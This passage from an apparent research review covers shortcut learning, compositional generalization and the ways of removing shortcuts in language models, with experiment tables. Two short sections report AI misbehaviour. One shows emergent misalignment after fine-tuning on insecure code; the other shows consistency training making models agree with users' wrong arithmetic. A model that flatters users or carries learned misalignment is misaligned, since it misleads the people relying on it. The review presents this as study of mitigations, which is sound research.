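| 0.5–1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
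| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 2–2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 3–5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

The step-by-step model soon did no better than guessing a digit, but this is weak evidence of a shortcut. The network used a learned vector for each position in the text, and the vectors for positions beyond 595 were untrained, which alone could explain much of the drop in accuracy. The recursive model restarts its position count in each new text, so it rarely reached an untrained position. Part of its decline came from subproblems longer than any in training. Without them, its accuracy on the longest calculations was 85.0%.

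#### Planted shortcuts

Six further experiments test for shortcuts directly. In each, the full text contained a signal that the recursive model could not read. The researchers made this signal always match the answer in the training data, then broke the match in the test.

In one experiment, the model computed a value *z*, squared it twice and added a second number, *Y*. In training, *Y* was always (*z* − *z*⁴) mod 10, which made the answer equal to *z*. With *z* = 3, for example, squaring twice gives 81, or 1 mod 10, and *Y* is 2, so the answer is 3. The step-by-step model could copy the 3 from earlier in its text. In the test, *Y* was random. If *Y* was 5, the right answer was 6, but copying still gave 3.

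In another experiment, models had to say whether a sum was even. In training, the answer was "true" when it appeared at an even position in the text and "false" when it appeared at an odd one, and the test reversed this. The table gives accuracy when the shortcut no longer worked, and the shortcut rate, which is the share of test items on which the step-by-step model gave the shortcut's answer.

| Planted shortcut | Recursive model (%) | Step-by-step model (%) | Shortcut rate (%) |
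|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an earlier result | 87.3 | 7.0 | 92.7 |
| Copy a number from a hidden step | 86.0 | 0.3 | 99.3 |
| Add the first three intermediate results | 95.7 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| Add the last three intermediate results | 99.7 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Add the positions of results equal to 0 | 97.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 |
| Check whether the answer's position is even | 99.7 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

The step-by-step model scored at least 99.7% on new items from every training distribution, so it had learned the training tasks. On the even-or-odd question, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. Its errors matched the shortcut so closely that untrained positions cannot easily explain them.

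These results are strong evidence that separate contexts block shortcuts in the hidden text, but they don't cover shortcuts inside a subproblem. The researchers left out versions in which the recursive model could work out the signal from its own text, because it could then learn the same shortcut. The networks were also small, had no pretraining on ordinary language, and were trained on calculations already divided into subproblems.

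The grid of texts and templates shows how much this restriction matters. Suppose one call classified the review and a separate call compared the class with the template. The second call would not receive the wording of the review, but its training would still cover only four pairs of class and template, and the shortcut "answer 0 unless the class is neutral" would still fit all four.

### Separate contexts around a large model

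Large language models can use separate contexts through a harness, the program that controls what text each call to the model receives and what happens to the output. In a common design, the model rereads its entire history before every action. Zhang and colleagues, who tested Qwen3.8-27B on chains of four tasks, studied an alternative called a Recursive Language Model. It stores a long document outside the prompt, and a root model writes code that cuts the document into pieces and sends them to fresh model calls. It is a harness around an existing pretrained model, unlike the recursive model in the arithmetic experiments.

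#### From short tasks to long ones

The researchers trained an open model with 30 billion weights, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on short versions of six tasks, both with and without a harness. They then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. A search task grew the most, from two hidden items in up to 64,000 tokens to eight in up to 4 million tokens.

Without a harness, the model often earned higher rewards on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the recursive harness, results on the long tasks closely followed those in training.

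The reason for the improvement depended on the task. When a short program could solve the problem, as in tracing links through a graph, a harness that could run code but not call other models also did well, because the same program works on a graph of any size. When the task required reading and judging every passage, code was not enough, and the recursive harness did better because it could send each passage to a separate call.

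Three other experiments changed the subject matter but kept the method of solution similar. In one, the researchers trained the model to find documents with a similar writing style, then tested it on finding similar mathematics problems. The recursive harness gave the best results in all three. The root model could reuse its plan for dividing up the work and leave the unfamiliar subject to model calls that could already handle it.

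#### What "locally in-distribution" means

Zhang and colleagues explain these results by saying that each call is "locally in-distribution" even when the whole task is not. They use the term for "prompts that language models can reasonably respond to", whether or not the model trained on anything like them. To check this explanation, they compared the root model's outputs in training and testing, and found that the outputs often shared much of their wording. They also measured how reliably the smaller calls succeeded, but did not look for the prompts used in those calls in the training data.

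This standard is much looser than that of a recombination test, which requires that a combination be absent from training. A call can count as locally in-distribution because the model recombines parts well, because it met the same combination in pretraining, or because the question is easy. The experiments therefore show that dividing a task can make it manageable, but not whether the model recombines anything within a call.

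Training on the six short tasks helped little on eight harder benchmarks that needed different ways of dividing the work, raising Qwen3.8-27B's average score in the recursive harness from 46.1 to 48.5. A version trained on artificial tasks that called for the plans these benchmarks needed reached 58.5. Claude Opus 5.5 had designed those tasks after studying separate examples from each benchmark, so the model still needed training that covered the kinds of plan it would use.

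On chains of four tasks, separate contexts also helped only once the model had learned both the individual tasks and how to pass them on. The model trained on the individual tasks completed 55.2% of the chains in one continuous context. After further training to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh call, it completed 77.5%. Suggesting this method in the prompt, without the further training, lowered the figure to 47.2%. The original Qwen3.8-27B, which had not learned the individual tasks, fell from 19.3% to 9.9% after the same training in handing tasks over.

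### How reinforcement learning can strengthen a combination

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more probable. Ordinary fine-tuning makes answers supplied by someone else more probable. Several of the experiments on recombination use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model generates a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives the score

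*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive score and lowers it for the others. If all the answers to a question are wrong, they receive equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from that question. With eight answers per question, a model that succeeds 10% of the time will produce at least one correct answer for 57% of questions, compared with 0.8% for a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time.

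Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, describe what happens to a useful step *E*, such as passing the result of one function to another. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that contain *E*, and Δ the difference in success rate between answers with and without it. Among the rewarded answers, the share containing *E* is higher than *p* by

*p*(1 − *p*)Δ / (overall success rate)

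Suppose 10% of answers contain the step and succeed half the time, while the rest succeed 5% of the time. The overall success rate is then 9.5%, and 53% of the rewarded answers contain the step. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a rare combination common quite quickly, but it has no such effect if no answers contain the step.

### Practising skills separately or together

By this reasoning, a model should gain more from practising combinations than from practising their parts, provided it sometimes gets the combinations right. Kong and colleagues tested this with 24 functions that transform strings. They fine-tuned a model on written solutions that applied three functions in a row, then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning, each lasting 300 steps. They tested the resulting models on unseen combinations of four functions.

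| Training | Accuracy on unseen combinations of four (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning on combinations of three | 42.6 |

Another experiment left a third of the functions out of the reinforcement learning data. Adding these functions back individually improved accuracy on longer combinations only a little, but adding back combinations that used them restored much of the lost accuracy.

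*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports the same asymmetry for operations on lists, search trees and three other data structures. One copy of Qwen3-4B was trained on single insertions and deletions, and another on sequences of them, for the same number of training steps. The training problems ranged in size from 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30. Training on single operations helped little with mixed sequences, but training on sequences also improved single operations.

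The gap was widest on a task that required working through several branches and merging their results. Every model was nearly perfect at the individual operations. On the full task, the copy trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew. The copy trained on full tasks did much better, though it also declined sharply.

The researchers explain the asymmetry with an inequality. If *ε* is the model's error rate on single operations, its error rate on a sequence of *T* operations is at most *C* · *ε*. The coverage factor *C* compares how often each situation arises in the sequence with how often it arose during training. At best, *C* equals *T*, so a 1% error rate on single operations guarantees an error rate of at most 20% over 20 operations. If one situation makes up half of the steps in the sequences but only 5% of the training, *C* is at least 10*T*, and the inequality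 guarantees nothing. Transfer from sequences to single operations is easier, because a model that completes whole sequences must at least get their first operations right.

A small test on tool use gave a similar result. Training on requests that needed one function call did not transfer well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several helped with both kinds.

#### Where the experiments conflict

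Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning teaches a general ability to combine skills. Their main task also used functions that transform strings. After reinforcement learning on combinations in one task, their model could combine skills in another task without practising combinations there, as long as it already had that task's individual skills. They report that next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

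*Select and Improve* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on chains of algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. Training on chains of three to five problems brought large gains when fine-tuning had included chains of two, but none when it had included only single problems, even though the model could solve the parts. The researchers say this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

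The results may conflict because the string model sometimes combined functions correctly before reinforcement learning and the algebra model did not. A model that has learned only single problems may almost never complete a chain of three, so there are few or no correct answers to reward. An experiment could check this by measuring each model's success rate before reinforcement learning and adding easier chains where that rate is close to zero.

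The kind of combination also matters. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but they usually failed on problems that needed both at once. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on six kinds of program that simulate moving objects, and the training transferred to programs that combined those kinds. The researchers suggest that programs can be combined by joining existing pieces of code, whereas the mathematics problems required a new line of reasoning. This explanation seems plausible, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

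### New combinations or more reliable answers

When reinforcement learning raises a model's accuracy, the model may have learned combinations it could not produce before, or it may just give right answers more often on questions it could already sometimes solve. To tell the two apart, researchers measure pass@*k*, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* generated answers is right. If the model has only become more reliable, pass@1 should rise much more than pass@*k* for a large *k*.

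Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, used reinforcement learning on several standard recombination datasets. They started from fine-tuned versions of two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and rewarded only outputs that were entirely correct. The table shows mean accuracy over three runs.

| Test | Llama, fine-tuned (%) | Llama, then rewarded (%) | Qwen, fine-tuned (%) | Qwen, then rewarded (%) |
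|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| Film questions, three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

Accuracy rose on every test, usually by only one to three percentage points. The COGS scores stayed below the 86% that a model can reach while failing every structure case. Giving partial credit for the right parts or the right pattern made little difference on most tests.

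Reinforcement learning with partial credit raised Llama's pass@1 on SCAN's longer outputs from 11.0% to 23.9%, but its pass@10 only from 23.8% to 24.4%. On the hardest split of the film questions, pass@1 rose from 77.9% to 83.4% and pass@10 hardly changed. After this training, the model solved about as many items in one attempt as it had previously solved in ten. Fu and Liu conclude that the training mainly moved correct answers up the model's ranking. They also found that wrong answers from the fine-tuned models contained more output fragments that were common in the training data, so the reward seems to have reduced the copying of familiar patterns.

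Yuan and colleagues respond to this interpretation by arguing that pass@*k* depends on how difficult the questions are. In their experiments, as *k* grew, the gap between models with and without reinforcement learning shrank on easy problems but widened greatly on hard ones. On easy problems, ten guesses may be enough to find the right combination by luck.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides better evidence about new combinations, because the researchers knew everything in the pretraining data. They pretrained a Transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on its own correct answers helped at first and then stopped helping. The pretrained model may still have solved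 some of these problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning could have found and strengthened those successes. Repeating this over many rounds can produce longer combinations than the pretrained model would ever have reached by sampling more answers.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had practised with, as well as new arrangements of operations. It mastered shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones.

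In the shortest-route experiments of Tong and colleagues, reinforcement learning made training more stable but never beat the best fine-tuned model, and it led to similar errors. On the data-structure tasks, by contrast, fine-tuning worked well on problems of familiar size but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning performed better. Which method works better evidently depends on the task and on how much the fine-tuning data cover.

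The difference between producing new combinations and answering more reliably is partly one of degree, since an answer that a model gives once in a million attempts is hardly available in practice. The experiments do not support the idea that reinforcement learning removes a model's dependence on the combinations it trained on. In one experiment by Kong and colleagues, accuracy on unseen combinations of three functions rose from 22% after fine-tuning to 55% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on combinations the model had trained on rose from 83% to 98%, so the gap narrowed from 61 points to 43. When the fine-tuning data left out four of the functions, the model reached only 36% on unseen combinations, even though reinforcement learning used all the functions.

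Rewarding correct answers also doesn't provide a counterexample to a shortcut. In the grid of texts and templates, a model that ignores the template can earn the full reward on every training item. Once it does so consistently, every answer in a group receives the same reward, so GRPO does not push the model toward the matching rule. That would require training questions on which the two rules give different answers, or a reward that depends on something besides the final answer.

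## Finding and removing shortcuts

Rewarding correct answers cannot remove a shortcut that gives the right answer on every training example. If developers cannot collect the data again, they can still rewrite or select from the examples they have, search for the shortcut, or change how fine-tuning adjusts the model.

### Filling the missing cells

The most direct way to remove a shortcut is to add the missing combinations to the training data. This is easy in the Yelp grid of Fang and colleagues, because any template can be attached to any review. Adding "It is terrible" to 2,000 positive reviews and "It is great" to 2,000 negative ones, all labeled 1, fills both COOD cells. The training set grows from 8,000 to 12,000 examples, and the text-only rule now gets only 67% of them right.

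Always answering 1 also scores 67%, since four of the six filled cells have that label. Enlarging the two matching cells would balance the labels but make the text-only rule more accurate again, because neutral reviews would still always have the label 1. To remove both problems, the training set needs all nine cells, with each matching cell twice as large as each of the others:

| Text class | "It is great" | "It is terrible" | "It is okay" |
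|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2,000 (label 0) | 1,000 (label 1) | 1,000 (label 1) |
| Negative | 1,000 (label 1) | 2,000 (label 0) | 1,000 (label 1) |
| Neutral | 1,000 (label 1) | 1,000 (label 1) | 2,000 (label 0) |

Every row and every column now contains 2,000 examples of each label, so neither the text nor the template alone predicts the label. But the repaired grid can no longer test recombination, because it contains every combination.

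Most cues are harder to remove. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses biographies of attorneys and paralegals, with gender as the shortcut. The researchers calculate how many examples each pairing of occupation and gender needs, then use real biographies where available and edited ones to make up any shortage. They edit the same number of biographies for each occupation, presumably because traces of editing could otherwise become a new shortcut.

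Adding counterexamples to the training data worked well in an early study, *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018). A sentence encoder trained on a standard inference dataset scored 45.4% on specially built comparison sentences. After training on both kinds of data, it scored 99.6% on the comparison sentences, and its accuracy on the standard dataset stayed at 85%. The added examples came from the same collection as the test examples, so the 99.6% measures in-distribution accuracy. Adding counterexamples also requires someone who knows the shortcut and can label the new examples correctly.

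### Recombining training examples automatically

A network can also learn to generate examples missing from the training data. Akyürek, Akyürek and Andreas (2020), in *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization*, trained a generator to rebuild each training example from pieces of two others. It might rebuild "walk twice" and its actions from "run twice" and "walk". The same operation applied to "run twice" and "jump" yields "jump twice", which the training data lack. They sampled 400 new examples, with an optional filter that kept only those containing rare words. They then trained an ordinary recurrent network on the original and new data combined.

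The table gives accuracy on two SCAN splits, without the filter for rare words.

| Training data | "Jump" (%) | "Around right" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original commands | 0 | 0 |
| With samples from an ordinary generator | 0 | 0 |
| With recombined pairs of examples | 88 | 82 |
| With examples from a hand-written swapping rule | 100 | 98 |

Only 74% of the generated examples for "jump" and 40% of those for "around right" were exactly correct. Akyürek and colleagues explain that most errors were harmless, because they involved either malformed commands that don't appear in any test or outputs with only a few wrong symbols.

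The method also helped with real languages. Models learned to identify grammatical features of words, such as tense, from 1,000 examples, including only eight past-tense and eight future-tense forms. On those two tenses in Swahili, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.75 to 0.85. Repeating the rare examples more often raised it only to 0.77, so most of the gain came from the new combinations.

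Recombination assumes that a swap changes the label in a predictable way. The hand-written rule treats two fragments as interchangeable if they occur in the same context, but Akyürek and colleagues show that this can fail. For example, in a language whose strings are a run of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, the rule can put an *a* after a *b*.

The rule would probably give wrong results on the Yelp grid too, because "It is great" and "It is terrible" look interchangeable there, as they do under Chang and colleagues' definition. Automatic recombination could therefore fill the missing cells with wrongly labelled examples that teach the shortcut.

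### Selecting examples by difficulty

Dataset cartography keeps the existing examples but trains on fewer of them. İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, first trained a Transformer on the full dataset for a few epochs and recorded how it handled each example. An example's confidence is the average probability of the right answer over *E* epochs:

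*μ*ᵢ = (1/*E*) Σ *p*ₑ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Its variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Examples with low confidence and low variability count as hard to learn. The researchers then trained a new network on the hardest third or half of the data, adding examples where needed to keep every word in the vocabulary.

For outputs of several symbols, the best measure of confidence was usually the geometric mean of the symbols' probabilities. If a network gives three symbols probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43, because a single low probability lowers the geometric mean more.

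| Training data | Film questions (%) | COGS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest third | 36.6 | 53.5 |
| Random third | 34.0 | 18.7 |
| Easiest third | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| All, in the same comparison | 38.7 | 42.5 |
| Hardest half | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| Random half | 35.2 | 30.2 |
| All, in the same comparison | 37.7 | 36.8 |

The choice of examples clearly mattered, since the easiest third was almost useless. The advantage over the full dataset is less certain. On COGS, accuracy had a standard deviation of about seven points across runs, and Csordás and colleagues had reached 81% with all the data and better training settings.

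Difficulty is also an ambiguous signal. Earlier work on datasets labelled by people found that the hardest examples were often labelling errors, and that examples with high variability helped most with unfamiliar data. COGS and the film questions were generated by programs, so they have no such errors. The Yelp grid contains no counterexamples to the text-only rule, so selection could not help by finding them.

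### Searching for shortcuts with executable tests

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for an unknown shortcut. Their procedure has four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false. One such test could check whether the second sentence contains "never".
2. The program runs every test on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
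3. For each surviving pattern, the researchers check whether the trained classifier overuses it on counterexamples. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the label, and a second model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, the pattern counts as a shortcut the classifier uses.
4. The confirmed tests divide the training data into groups with and without each pattern, which the researchers balance for further training.

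The third stage matters because a classifier may not use a pattern that predicts the label in the data. On MNLI, the search selected ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six, and these results were the same in three training runs. Neither model used the pattern with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although that pattern multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten.

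On the CivilComments toxicity data, both models used all ten selected patterns when tested with edits that could remove several patterns at once. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT used nine. The patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, all except "male" and "female".

The researchers could test five patterns in one set of film reviews and eight in another, and BERT used none of them as shortcuts. They expected this, because words such as "great" predict sentiment by expressing it. The sentiment test used one model and one training run.

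Training on the balanced groups raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test of misleading word overlap, from 52.4% to 65.0%, with at most 1.2 points lost on MNLI. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's gain is less impressive given that Tu and colleagues reached 62.5% by fine-tuning BERT-base for longer. On CivilComments, BERT's accuracy on its worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% achieved by an earlier method that used human group labels. The best training method differed between the two datasets.

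In a hand check, 94 of 100 edited texts kept their label. But an edit can change more than the target pattern, and removing several patterns together overstates the effect of each. The method also misses any shortcut that a short test cannot express, such as one based on topic or style. The cue behind the text-only rule, that the review is neutral, is probably one of these. Even with a perfect test for neutral reviews, the counterexample check would have no data, because every neutral review in the grid has the label 1.

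### Changing what fine-tuning learns

Some methods leave the data unchanged and reduce the influence of examples that a shortcut can solve. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) first trains a weak model, which tends to pick up shallow rules, and then trains the main model with the two models' probabilities multiplied together. When the main model is undecided between two labels and the weak model gives the correct one 95%, the combined probability is also 95%, which leaves an error of only 5%. On a counterexample, where the weak model gives the correct label 5%, the error is 19 times as large. Nobody has to identify the shortcut, but the method can lower in-distribution accuracy and needs counterexamples to emphasise.

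#### Removing the strongest direction of change

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the shortcut in the weights. They fine-tune a model once in the ordinary way, using small adjustments to its weight matrices. For each matrix, they find the strongest direction in the adjustment, described by two unit vectors *u* and *v*. They then discard the adjustments and fine-tune again from the start, removing that direction from every update *g*:

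*g* ← *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ *uv*ᵀ

The term in angle brackets measures how much of *g* lies along *uv*ᵀ. Anything the pretrained model already stored in that direction stays in place, so the method prevents new reliance on a feature without deleting the feature.

The method rests on three assumptions. The unwanted feature must push the weights the same way in every example, the task must be varied enough to spread its own push over many directions, and the link between task and feature must be surprising to the pretrained model, so that the feature's push is strong. With enough data, the match between the direction found and the true one is then at least

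1 − 2*m* / (*a*√*r*)

where *a* is the strength of the feature's push, *m* the strength of the task's average push and *r* the number of directions over which the task spreads. If *a* is five times *m* and *r* is 16, the match is at least 0.9. If *a* equals *m* and *r* is 1, the formula gives −1 and guarantees nothing.

The experiments concern unwanted behaviour that spreads beyond the training task. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight coding model on insecure code made 59.1% of its answers to general questions misaligned, or 4.0% excluding incoherent answers. The projection reduced both figures to zero, while the model still produced insecure code on 92.3% of test tasks, compared with 93.9% without the projection. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, the projection reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%.

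The third dataset was financial advice from Reddit, of which 70% leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other topics from 0.34 to 0.47. With the projection, it rose only to 0.40, and the model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 for quality, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.69 for the original model.

These unwanted features are separable from the task, but the shortcut in the Yelp grid is an alternative way of doing the task. Both the text-only rule and the matching rule depend on judging the review's sentiment. The strongest direction of change might encode that sentiment, so removing it could make the model worse at applying either rule.

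#### Separating the shortcut from the label

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) addresses a shortcut that the developer already knows about. At each layer, Singh fits one linear classifier to predict the task label from the model's internal vectors and another to predict the shortcut. Entanglement is the absolute cosine similarity of the classifiers' weight vectors, |cos(*w*ₜ, *w*ₛ)|, which is 0 when the vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel. Singh then adds a penalty during fine-tuning to reduce entanglement.

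Singh tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models with about one billion weights on three shortcuts. In one version of a film-review task, the label matched the use of capital letters, and in another it matched a prefix naming the speaker. The third shortcut was word overlap in MNLI. The table gives accuracy after training on data in which 99% of examples fitted the shortcut. The test data either lacked the shortcut or, for MNLI, had overlap balanced across labels.

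| Shortcut and model | Ordinary (%) | With penalty (%) | Retraining on errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters, Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Capital letters, Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 | 62.7 |
| Speaker prefix, Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| Speaker prefix, Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Word overlap, Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 | 81.6 |
| Word overlap, Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 | 81.6 |

The penalty had no effect on results for the speaker prefix. Classifiers could identify the prefix almost perfectly from the internal vectors, but its direction was already nearly perpendicular to the label's. Evidently, a model can encode a cue without relying on it heavily. The four gains in the other rows are all exactly 10.0 points, which is odd for separate training runs, so the size of the effect needs independent confirmation.

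The last column shows a method called Just Train Twice, which trains a model, gives the examples it got wrong five times the weight, and trains again. With capital letters, Llama got only 7 of 10,000 training examples wrong in the first round, so there were almost no examples to give extra weight in the second.

### Prior knowledge and recombination tests

The methods differ in how much a developer must know beforehand, and few of the tests used withheld combinations.

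| Method | Must the developer know the shortcut? | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Filling cells by hand | Yes | Combinations already added to training |
| Recombining examples (Akyürek and colleagues) | No | Recombined data (SCAN) |
| Selecting hard examples (İnce and colleagues) | No | Recombined data (film questions, COGS) |
| Training beside a weak model (*Learning from others' mistakes*) | No | Ordinary robustness sets |
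| Executable tests (Ravuru and Srivastava) | No | Ordinary robustness sets |
| Removing a direction (Gilligan-Lee and colleagues) | No | Questions unrelated to the task |
| Penalising entanglement (Singh) | Yes | Shortcut-free or balanced data |

The two methods tested on recombined data used networks without pretraining. İnce and colleagues chose such networks partly because exposure during pretraining can inflate a model's score. The results for methods designed for pretrained models do not show whether a repaired model would handle combinations absent from its fine-tuning data.

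### Why agreement and confidence can mislead

Training a model to give consistent answers needs no new labels, which makes it attractive when data are biased. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested this on a missing-cell problem for pretrained models. The models were first fine-tuned on the restaurant reviews in which "ambiance" always signals positive sentiment. They then labelled further examples themselves, for instance by choosing the most confident of three answers, and were trained on those labels. The test used the 4,279 reviews left out of the biased set, which either mentioned ambiance but were negative or were positive without mentioning it, so it was a recombination test.

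Reliance on the shortcut fell in about half of the 173 runs. Two other methods trained a model to respond similarly to prompts with and without a misleading cue. Matching the model's internal vectors for the two versions of a prompt increased reliance on the shortcut by 9.5 percentage points on average, and matching its outputs reduced it by 13.2, but neither change was statistically significant over 20 runs.

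Consistency training did clearer harm on a related task, in which models learned to check users' arithmetic from examples where the user was always right. Agreeing with the user therefore fitted all the training data. Consistency training made the models agree with wrong answers less often in only 25% of 174 runs. Agreement with wrong answers rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but did not rise in the instruction-trained versions. If a model always follows a shortcut, its answers are already consistent, so consistency training does not push it away from the shortcut.

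Confidence has the same weakness. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on invented people whose surnames predicted facts such as their birthplace. The surname determined the fact with probability *ρ*, and otherwise the fact was random. As *ρ* rose, standard methods for detecting made-up answers all became much less accurate, including those based on the model's uncertainty and those that used linear classifiers on its internal vectors.

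Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well at high *ρ*, and models with up to a billion weights did no better than smaller ones. Some of the models' guesses about these people would be right, since at *ρ* = 0.9 the surname gives the correct fact at least 90% of the time. But the models present their guesses as fact, and the guesses are wrong for people who don't fit the pattern.

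Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in four larger models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on short factual questions. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, the models were more confident and repeated the same answer more often, and detectors were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Shared articles are only a rough measure of a shortcut, because names linked by a true fact also appear together. The controlled experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a wrong answer from a shortcut can look as certain as a remembered fact.
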